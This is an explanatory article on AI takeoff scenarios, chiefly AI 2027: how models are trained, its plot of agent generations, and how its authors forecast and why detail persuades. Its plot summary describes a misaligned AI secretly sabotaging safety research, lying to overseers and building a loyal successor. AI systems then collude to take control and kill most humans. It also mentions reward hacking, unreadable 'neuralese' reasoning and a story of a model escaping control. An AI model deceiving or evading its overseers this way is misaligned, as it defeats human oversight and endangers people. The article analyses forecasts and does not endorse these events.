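# AI takeoff scenarios built on successive agent generations: how they work and what makes them plausible

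## What an AI takeoff scenario is, and the story AI 2027 tells

An AI takeoff scenario is a narrative forecast of how artificial intelligence might go from helping programmers to outperforming people at every kind of mental work within a few years. It describes events step by step, with dates and actors. In most such stories, AI companies use each new model to help develop the next, so development speeds up as the models improve. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

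### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers don't choose these numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in a text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. At first the network learns something like reflexes. *AI 2027* gives the example of completing "Pleased to meet" with "you". After roughly an internet's worth of text, the network has learned an enormous number of facts and can write in the style of almost any author, because both help it predict the next word.

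A network in this state continues documents but does not yet answer requests. It needs a second round of training to become an assistant. In one common method, which Kokotajlo and Lifland describe in the notes to the scenario, the developer gives the network a prompt that presents the text to follow as a conversation with a helpful, honest and harmless chatbot. The developer collects what the network writes, then trains the network on that text with the prompt removed. Afterwards the network behaves as if the prompt were always there.

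The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well. The grader is often software. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives examples ranging from calculus checkers to scripts that confirm an online shopping order was correct. The method suits coding and mathematics, where a program can usually tell a right answer from a wrong one, much better than it suits choosing a good research question. Because it rewards what the grader can detect, a model may learn to fool the grader instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

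All this produces a file of weights, which is several terabytes in size for the models in *AI 2027*. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run thousands of copies of the model at once. This is important in takeoff stories because it explains why a company with one good AI researcher immediately has many, and why a rival would want to steal the file.

Developers measure training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) about 2 × 10²⁵. The first fictional model in *AI 2027* takes 10²⁷, fifty times as many as GPT-4. Progress also comes from better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same number of operations. *AI 2027* credits them with about half of the progress in AI up to the time of writing.

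### Tools, agents and takeoff

A tool does one thing when a person asks for it, such as turning bullet points into an email or a request into a few lines of code. An agent takes a goal and works towards it through many steps, using other software and checking the results before it continues. The difference is one of degree, and it lies in how long the system can carry on before a person has to step in.

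Long tasks are hard because small error rates compound. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, but at 99.9% per step it will finish about 90% of the time. So a small gain in reliability, or some skill at noticing errors, can quite suddenly make a hopeless agent useful. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo held a similar view when the project began. Kokotajlo thought the models already seemed very good at most things other than long chains of action, and that what remained was mainly to train them for those.

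Agents matter to AI research because they can work without a researcher operating them, whereas a tool saves time only while someone uses it. A company can leave a competent agent running overnight, in as many copies as its chips allow. If those copies find better algorithms, the company can train a better agent, which then does the research better and faster. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In *AI 2027*, it looks more like a company's research staff designing their successors than a program rewriting its own code.

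An intelligence explosion happens if the loop speeds up, with each round of improvement arriving sooner than the last. It may not speed up, because easy discoveries run out and experiments need chips, which better software can't produce overnight. A company might automate much of its research and see only a modest, steady gain.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The takeoff in *AI 2027* is fast. Coding is fully automated in March 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives nine months later. The authors thought the progress they assign to 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

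### The plot of AI 2027

The story opens in mid-2025, when AI agents look impressive in demonstrations but handle ordinary errands badly. OpenBrain, a fictional American company that represents whichever firm is ahead, is building the world's largest datacentres and trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. By late 2025 it has released Agent-0 to the public and is using a stronger model, Agent-1, internally. With Agent-1's help, it is soon improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could unaided. In mid-2026 the Chinese government, short of advanced chips, begins to pool the country's AI research around a single company, the fictional DeepCent.

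Agent-2 follows in January 2027, and OpenBrain keeps it in-house. In February Chinese spies steal its weights, which puts DeepCent close behind. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help produce Agent-3, which in March writes code better than any human engineer. By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. In July the company sells the public a cheaper version of Agent-3 and announces that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI).

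Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, because its training gave it different aims from those OpenBrain tried to instil. It quietly undermines the company's safety research and plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4. Researchers find warning signs but no proof. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a joint committee of government officials and company executives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

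The story forks here. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which OpenBrain puts to work in November, and most senior officials soon trust it. Robot factories multiply through 2028. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a shared successor replaces them both. The successor answers to the two AIs and to neither country. In mid-2030, it kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

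In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. Outside experts join the company, catch copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and shut it down. OpenBrain returns to less capable models that reason in readable English and builds on them, reaching superintelligence that follows human orders in April 2028. Humanity survives, and a small committee of executives and officials controls the superintelligence.

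80,000 Hours sums up the race ending as extinction and the slowdown ending as an irreversible concentration of power. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the course they found most plausible, and added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like from the same starting point. They recommend neither. Lifland told AXRP that they had also tried to write a version in which humanity gains much more than a few months of extra time, but could not make the geopolitics believable. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's fix works, but the company has too little time to be sure of that.

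### Who wrote it, and what the date means

Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. Lifland has a strong record in forecasting competitions, Larsen had worked in AI safety research and policy, and Dean, then a Harvard student, handled computing hardware and security. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

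The title *AI 2027* has caused a good deal of confusion. 2027 was the team's modal year for the intelligence explosion, meaning the single most likely one. Their medians, the years by which they gave it even odds, were later. This is because superintelligence cannot arrive before today but could take decades longer than expected, and those late possibilities push the median later without moving the mode. On publication, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other members of the team put theirs in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They left the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and, Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

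Many readers still took the title as a flat prediction. When the AI Futures Project issued new forecasts, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, compared the old mode with the new medians, and the group published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Comparing a mode with a median exaggerates how much the group's forecasts have changed, though it doesn't mean they haven't changed at all. A fair test has to compare modes with modes or medians with medians.

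### Other scenarios of the kind

Similar works appeared before and after *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year sketch of the following five years, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, argued in the essay series "Situational Awareness" (2024) that AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and that an intelligence explosion would follow. Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025) is a short story about a misaligned model that escapes its developer's control.

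The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) scenarios mentioned above, which start in mid-2025, instead offer five storylines with two endings each. They are sorted by whether AI quickly automates AI research and whether one actor or many control the result. In one storyline, "Plateau", progress stalls and a takeoff need not happen. The newest of the group is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which most of the *AI 2027* team published with new co-authors in July 2026. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), presents it as a recommendation. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They do this through a deal between the major powers for what Axios' *First look* (2026) reports as a "verified slowdown".

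### What the story depends on

The argument behind a scenario like *AI 2027* is a series of claims, each building on the one before. Successive models have to get better at long tasks until one can take over the coding at a leading AI company, and this has to happen within a few years for the dates to hold. Automated coding then has to speed up AI research as a whole, even though coding is only part of the work, and the gains have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ones. The developer has to continue despite warning signs, which is much more plausible if it has competitors. Those competitors have to stay close, whether through theft, imitation or their own work, because a company with a lead of several years could pause to investigate. Finally, training has to leave the agents with aims that nobody intended, and the people and programs overseeing them have to miss this or fail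 to act on it.

The story depends more on automated research speeding up further research than on the date or the theft. Without that feedback, Agent-4 would not arrive six months after Agent-3, and people would have years to examine each model before the next one replaced it. AI would still be a powerful technology, but there would be no takeoff. The plot would still work if the date slipped by five years, or if the theft never happened, provided DeepCent kept up by other means.

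## How such a scenario is written and why it convinces

Kokotajlo's team started from the present and wrote forwards, rather than looking for a plot to fit that chain of claims. Kokotajlo had settled on this method for his 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of the coming year, assumed it had happened, wrote the year after that, and repeated the process. He argued in the essay that most authors work backwards from an ending they have already chosen.

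### Writing forwards

The *AI 2027* team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. Lifland wrote an early version at the start of 2024. The draft that became the published text dates from that December, as Kokotajlo recalls in the jasmi.news podcast interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Starting over let the team fix a middle that no longer fit the ending. It also introduced some of the backward reasoning they wanted to avoid, because after one complete draft they knew where the story tended to go.

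When the team reached 2027 in the scenario, they paused to play war games, also called tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and AI companies. *AI 2027* gives the number of exercises behind the scenario as about 25, while AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives it as more than a dozen and reports over 30 run in all. In one game, the players told their advanced AIs to build a reliable lie detector. Two rival governments could then question each other's leaders every day about treaty violations, which made a treaty credible. The president in the game also used the device to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors before. They considered turning one of the games directly into the scenario, but instead borrowed ideas from the games and wrote the plot themselves.

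The team circulated the draft at the end of December 2024, and more than 100 people left comments. They asked reviewers from congressional offices and Washington think tanks about politics, but Kokotajlo admits that nobody really knew the answers. He thinks that in an earlier draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, became law, which it never did. In the published story Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election, and Kokotajlo warns readers not to make much of that. The team later added the hopeful ending, partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

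*AI 2027* comes with quantitative supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff speed and the goals of future AIs. In the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told the host, Daniel Filan, that the story illustrates only some of them. The team made the computing forecast early and used its numbers in the plot. They also listed hypotheses about what an advanced AI might want and gave their fictional models the ones they considered most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. Moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so these forecasts influenced the spacing of the milestones but otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning. That explanation may still be right, but because it came late, its agreement with the story doesn't count as a test of the story.

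### Why the likeliest path is an odd one

A writer working forwards has to choose one continuation out of many at every step. Lifland pointed out that always choosing the most likely one produces a strangely uneventful future. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the writer leaves it out every month, even though it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years (1 − 0.97²⁴). The team tried to allow for this, but Lifland suspects they should have included more surprises. However, each surprise gives critics an improbable event to point to.

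Similarly, even the most likely year for takeoff can have a low probability. A forecaster might give takeoff a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 43% spread thinly over later years and "never". Her modal year is 2027 and her median is 2030. If she sets her story in 2027, she has picked the most likely year but still thinks there is an 82% chance that takeoff won't happen then. These numbers are invented, but the authors' own forecasts had a similar shape, so a later takeoff would not by itself show that they had reasoned badly.

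### Starting from a grid instead

The Centre for Future Generations built its storylines from a list of variables. According to its method notes, researchers collected 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. They reduced each to a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether one developer leads the rest by a year. From the 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers, they removed those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) also sort the storylines by speed and control, but they offer this simpler scheme only as a loose guide for readers.

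Building a grid forces researchers to consider worlds they don't expect, including one where progress stalls. The grid doesn't show how likely each world is, and CFG decided against assigning probabilities. Its researchers also chose scenarios partly for their usefulness to policymakers. They left out worlds where powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, though they said such worlds are not necessarily unlikely. The share of storylines that end badly is therefore not an estimate of the odds of a bad outcome.

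CFG's work is not independent of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's 20 experts, and its researchers used the computing forecast from *AI 2027* as an upper bound for their own.

### What the plausibility rests on

Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic efficiency and test scores. A trend that has held for several years is decent evidence about the next one or two, and the authors call this part "substantially more grounded" than the rest. From 2027 onwards, they assume that AI-assisted research accelerates these trends, and how much is a matter of judgement. On their website, they say that April 2027, just after the fictional company has built its superhuman coder, is the last point that feels close to a robust prediction. By the time the story reaches October 2027, they compare their task to guessing the moves of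 a much stronger chess player. Nearly all the events that make the scenario alarming fall in the part they trust least. Their own scoring of the forecast so far, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, covers only the better-grounded part.

Where there is no trend to extrapolate, the team uses causal models. A causal model describes a mechanism, such as automated coders shortening research projects, and puts a number on each part. A critic can then replace one number and see how much the answer changes. But the answer is only as good as the inputs, and for an event without precedent many inputs have to be guesses. The team asked FutureSearch, a forecasting group, for independent estimates. This protects against one person's biases, but it can't do much about gaps in knowledge that all the forecasters share.

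War games are good for finding moves that nobody had considered, like the lie detector, but they are much weaker as evidence about dates. The standard exercise opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen it. Thirty games that begin this way cannot show that either event will happen. They can suggest how people might respond, though the results vary. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. The cyberattacks are the most reliable finding, since they happen regardless of who is playing. Past players include AI researchers, congressional staffers and journalists, who may know the subject well, but real officials with careers and countries at stake could behave differently.

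Insider experience also gives the scenario some credibility. Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, and he describes it as an open secret that many people at AI companies expect roughly what *AI 2027* depicts. Insiders are well placed to know what their employers are trying to do, but not necessarily whether it will work, and people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join such a company. Private knowledge may also have shaped Kokotajlo's views less than readers suppose. In a later comment on his 2021 essay, he wrote that his forecasts had moved earlier mainly because of public information, and less because of anything he saw at OpenAI.

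That leaves the author's record and the detail of the story itself, which probably do most to persuade ordinary readers.

### How the 2021 essay turned out

In "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo expected developers to have models write notes to themselves while working on a problem, a technique now called chain of thought. He also expected developers to combine models into "bureaucracies" that check one another's work, much like today's agent frameworks. He foresaw training runs costing over $100 million and an American fight with China over chips. He expected developers to shift around 2025 from making models bigger to letting them run longer, and AI assistants to become useful in 2026.

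Collier (2026) went through the essay's wrong predictions with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological territories, each with its own software, but now thinks he was probably wrong. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected agents to come from language models trained on games such as Diplomacy, but developers trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. The essay also mentions Kamala Harris's election in 2024. He underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026, and now puts the number in the billions.

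In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader graded 35 predictions about the first three years:

| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of predictions graded fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the marks, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who was Kokotajlo's colleague by then. The grader had the impression that technical predictions did better than social ones. If so, that is a reason to trust the later parts of *AI 2027* less, because their plot depends on spies, leaks and committee votes.

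Some of the grades are also open to dispute. The essay predicted that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024, which the grader counted among its most impressive hits and Collier counted as a miss. Another celebrated hit was its figure of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run to date. But CFG takes Grok 3's training run to be the largest completed in 2024, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times as much. Grok 3 wasn't released until February 2025, so the verdict depends on whether a model counts when its training ends or when the public gets it.

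The 35 predictions are not 35 independent tests, because many of the technical hits follow from a single bet that language models would keep improving and developers would turn them into agents. Anyone who made that bet in 2021 would have got several predictions right. People also study this essay because it did well, but this selection effect is probably modest, since very few people were publishing dated scenarios at the time. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of others could have done as well if they had written one.

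A more serious limit is that the essay ends in 2026, before any takeoff. Kokotajlo later said that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI took over that year, and that he expected a technological singularity (change too rapid for people to follow) between 2027 and 2029. He had stopped partly because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write. His track record therefore supports his judgement about how text predictors would become agents, but provides very little evidence about an intelligence explosion. He told Collier that this record should count for "certainly not zero, but not infinite either", and added that *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead but has to get more technological transitions right.

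### Why detail persuades

Each step added to a story makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the full sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% per step it is 35%, and at 70% it is 3%. Some steps in *AI 2027* are much less likely than that. Lifland recalls the team giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals they assigned to their misaligned AI. If one of the ten steps is 15% likely and the other nine are 80% likely, the chance of the full sequence falls to about 2%. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the probability of literally this scenario is extremely small.

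Adding details to a scenario can only lower its probability, but psychologists have found that it often makes the scenario seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second description. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. They called this error the conjunction fallacy.

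Experts make this mistake too. At a forecasting congress in 1982, the same researchers asked 115 professional analysts about the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. The invasion gave the analysts a cause they could picture, which made the more specific event seem over three times as likely. Each analyst saw only one version. Someone who reads a single detailed scenario is in much the same position, because they have no less detailed version to compare it with.

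Simply imagining an outcome has a similar effect. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll reported asking people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. Explaining the event made people rate it as more likely, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

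How easily readers can imagine a scenario also affects how likely they find it. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented illness. This raised the students' estimates of their chance of catching it when the symptoms were familiar, like headaches and muscle aches, but lowered them when the symptoms were hard to picture, like an inflamed liver. By the same logic, Alexander's rewriting could have made *AI 2027* more believable without adding any evidence. The experiments were short and used simple events, so they don't show how far a long, researched forecast moves its readers, but they do give readers a reason to distrust the feeling of being convinced.

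The authors are susceptible to the same effect. Kokotajlo values scenario writing because working through the steps sometimes shows him that an outcome is more plausible than he had thought. Some of that is real learning, as with the lie detectors. But people who spend a year explaining how an intelligence explosion happens would probably come to find it more likely anyway, and it is hard for them to distinguish that effect from real learning.

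One remedy is to explain a different outcome as well. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people who did this were less swayed by their first explanation. The two endings of *AI 2027* help only a little, because they split in October 2027, when the takeoff is well under way. Superintelligence arrives by spring 2028 in both, so someone who reads both still hasn't imagined progress stalling. CFG's "Plateau" is more useful for that. The AI Futures Project also held a contest for rival scenarios, but it drew only about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most of them poor.

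### When one path can stand for many

Defenders of scenarios answer the multiplication argument by pointing out that the steps are correlated, that one story represents a family of similar ones, and that concrete claims can be publicly shown to be wrong, which rarely happens with vague ones.

Correlation between the steps can greatly raise the probability that all of them happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research is the sort of problem that can be automated. If it is, each of ten steps has a 95% chance of happening. If it isn't, each has only a 25% chance. Any single step is then 60% likely on average, and a critic who multiplies ten of these 60% chances together gets 0.6%. But because the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the true figure is about 30% (half of 0.95¹⁰, plus almost nothing). The reply therefore works against anyone who judges each step in isolation and multiplies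 the results, but not against the 11% above, because the figures behind it already assumed that the earlier steps had happened and so already account for the correlation.

The appeal to a family of paths works for steps that have substitutes. If only four of the ten steps are needed for a takeoff and the other six are incidental, the relevant probability is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In the SB 1047 episode, for example, the team got a law wrong and hardly had to change the plot. The appeal fails for any step that every path has to pass through. No similar scenario reaches a fast takeoff unless automated research speeds itself up, so vivid writing about spies and treaties can't make up for a weak case on that point. The appeal also fails if the authors never say which futures belong to the family, because almost any outcome can then be called "broadly similar" after the event.

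Readers can tell within months whether events are running ahead of a scenario or behind it if it makes dated claims about computing power, test scores and revenue. Two people who have each written a scenario can also find exactly where they disagree, which is much harder when one believes in "fast takeoff" and the other in "slow". But passing the early checks gives only limited support to the later claims, because many people who expect no intelligence explosion would also predict steadily improving agents. The claims that set *AI 2027* apart can't be checked until 2027, and by then the takeoff will have either begun or failed to appear.

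## The generations of agents and what separates them

*AI 2027* divides the path from coding assistant to superintelligence into six models, Agent-0 to Agent-5. Kokotajlo's team expresses the usefulness of most of them as a research progress multiplier, the number of weeks OpenBrain would need without AI to match the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take but excludes gains from training on more chips.

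| Model | Date in the story | Training compute | New skill | Multiplier | Copies and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Late 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Coding and web tasks, done unreliably | – | – |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025, in-house | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Fast at well-specified coding problems, weak at long tasks | 1.5 in early 2026, 2 for the latest version | – |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | – | Almost level with top experts at research engineering | 3 | Thousands |
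| Agent-3 | March 2027 | – | Codes better than any human | 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August | 200,000, equal to 50,000 top coders at 30 times human speed |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | – | Better at AI research than any human | 50 | 300,000, thinking 50 times faster than people |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | – | Far beyond the best human researchers, and quick to master other fields | – | 400,000, with a shared memory |

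A dash means the story gives no figure. OpenBrain's new datacentres could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, but by June 2027 the company prefers to keep improving Agent-3 by trial and error rather than start another giant training run. The later multipliers look small compared with the number of AI copies at work because the copies share a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

### What changes in training

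OpenBrain builds Agent-1 to be good at AI research, because automating that research helps the company pull ahead of its rivals. The training includes a lot of coding and web browsing, which also happens to make Agent-1 a good hacker. It has learned more facts than any human, but it is bad at long tasks, even simple ones, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. People get the most out of it by breaking a day's work into small pieces.

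Agent-2's training never really ends. With Agent-1's help, OpenBrain produces huge amounts of synthetic training data and keeps only the best of it. The company also spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves solving long tasks. It trains Agent-2 almost continuously with reinforcement learning on games, coding challenges and research problems. Every day, OpenBrain updates the weights using data that the previous day's version generated.

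Agent-3 depends on two breakthroughs, which thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to find. One changes how the model thinks. A language model runs its calculations through a stack of layers to produce a token, a word or part of a word. Later steps can look back at earlier intermediate results, but the output of the last layers can return to the first layers only as a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), whereas the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. In the story, OpenBrain feeds that state directly back into the early layers, and this connection could carry more than 1,000 times as much information. Kokotajlo's team calls the result "neuralese" because people can't read it.

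As far as the team knew in April 2025, no leading company was using this technique in its best models. A model that thinks in neuralese can't learn from many tokens of a text at once, which slows training, and the team guessed that the gain was too small to justify this. They expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027, but also described other ways the story could reach a similar point, such as models that reason in an efficient artificial language.

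Agent-3's other breakthrough is a better version of iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain lets a model use far more computing power than usual on a problem, by thinking for longer or running as many copies, and keeps the best answers. It then trains the model to reach those answers quickly, and repeats the process with the improved model. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go in much the same way. The method works only if good answers can be told from bad ones, which is easy for Go but hard for a research plan. Kokotajlo's team assumes that by 2027 models will be able to grade research as well, and much of the later story depends on this assumption.

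Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and then gets far more training. Because coding is automated, OpenBrain can quickly build exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks. In one exercise, a thousand copies receive a few hundred chips and some research problems, and are scored on how impressive their progress is. The copies doing research also make learning more efficient, until the model uses computation only about 4,000 times less efficiently than the human brain.

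To build Agent-5, Agent-4 first figures out how tiny neural networks work, then scales up its methods until it can understand itself. It rewrites much of its own network as readable, though very long, computer code. The earlier agents are more plausible. Agent-1 and Agent-2 mostly extend methods that companies were already using in 2025. Agent-3 depends on two techniques succeeding at about the same time, and Agent-5 depends on a science of neural networks that doesn't exist yet.

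### The milestones

"Agent-3" is fictional, so forecasters need milestones that can apply to any model. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defined four: the superhuman coder (SC), the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, revised some of these and added the automated coder (AC) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

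| Milestone | Test | Nearest model in the story |
|---|---|---|
| AC | A company's coding goes as fast with AI alone, on 5% of its computing power, as with human coders alone | Agent-2 |
| SC | On 5% of its computing power, a company can run 30 agents for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than its best coder | Agent-3 |
| SAR | AI alone chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best, and also passes the AC test | Late Agent-3 or Agent-4 |
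| SIAR | The AI is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median one | Agent-5 |
| TED-AI | Given a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | Early Agent-5 |
| ASI | The AI could do the same jobs, but at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional | Agent-5 by December 2027 |

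The table gives the later definition of SAR. The original required AI to do the best researcher's whole job 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers. The later definition is considerably easier to meet, so forecasts for "SAR" made in 2025 and 2026 are about different events.

Similarly, an automated coder (AC) is easier to achieve than a superhuman coder (SC). A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 very fast agents to have an SC. It would have an AC once it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, even if those engineers were still doing valuable work. Agent-2 probably qualifies, and the story calls it OpenBrain's "automated coder" in one passage.

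The AI Futures Project measures "twice as far above" in the SIAR test in standard deviations, a unit for how far someone is from the average of a group. If a company's best researcher were three standard deviations above its median researcher, roughly the best of 740 people, a SIAR would be nine above the median. No human population is large enough to be likely to include such a person. No firm evidence supports the scale that far out, so SIAR works better as a marker in a model than as something an evaluator could test.

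TED-AI must be able to do 95% of remote jobs, but not all at once, since that might take more chips than the United States has. It must be able to do any 10% of them at once using half of the country's AI computing power. This makes it the milestone closest to what most people mean by AGI, and the first in the table that covers much more than AI research.

### Why coding comes before research taste

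AI research consists of choosing experiments and carrying them out. Carrying them out is mostly coding and monitoring. Choosing them takes research taste, the skill of deciding which questions are worth pursuing, which experiment would help answer them, and what to conclude from the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master coding first because there is much more code to learn from and code is easier to check. A coding exercise can be scored in seconds. It may take months to find out whether a research idea is good, and a failure may be due to bad luck or poor execution.

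The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected the same order before the scenario appeared. They judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they thought AI still had trouble with reasoning, novelty and reliability.

A superhuman coder (SC) with poor research taste would be a very fast assistant that people still had to direct. For a takeoff, coding skill has to lead to research taste somehow. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what might separate the first SC from the first superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and estimated how long human researchers would need to close each gap without AI assistance or additional chips.

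| What the first superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Time for humans to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 15% | None |
| Training exercises in research, no more expensive than those for coding | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Training exercises in research that take much more computing power | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A solution to some scientific problem | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

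A model that codes as well as a great engineer could need almost nothing more to gain a great scientist's research taste. This would be true if great engineers and great scientists share the same general skills, such as planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know, because the model already has the knowledge.

If exercises for training research skills don't exist, someone has to invent them. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest asking a model to predict the result of an experiment before it runs. Another exercise would ask a model whose training data ends six months ago to pick the most promising breakthroughs since then. In both cases the answer already exists or soon will, so a program can grade the model. But they admit that many research skills can't be graded against a known answer, which could be a serious obstacle. They reply that the same is true of much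 coding, since no test can fully check whether code is secure and does what the scientist intended. Whatever method produced a superhuman coder (SC) may therefore also work for research.

The scientific problem might be that research requires learning from very few examples, which current training methods do badly. A coder rarely needs this because millions of people have written similar programs, but a scientist working on something new has only a handful of results to go on. If this is the problem, faster coding would help with the search for a better training method but wouldn't guarantee finding one.

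The percentages are personal estimates, and they give only a 15% chance that there is no gap between SC and SAR. In the story, SAR arrives five months after SC. Apart from that possibility, almost all of this speed comes from automated coders closing a gap that would take people years. The later AI Futures Project model tracks coding and research taste separately. When Kokotajlo checked it with his own settings, AI reached the taste of a median company researcher at about the time it made coders ten times faster. He found that plausible, but nobody has yet measured both skills for long enough to confirm it.

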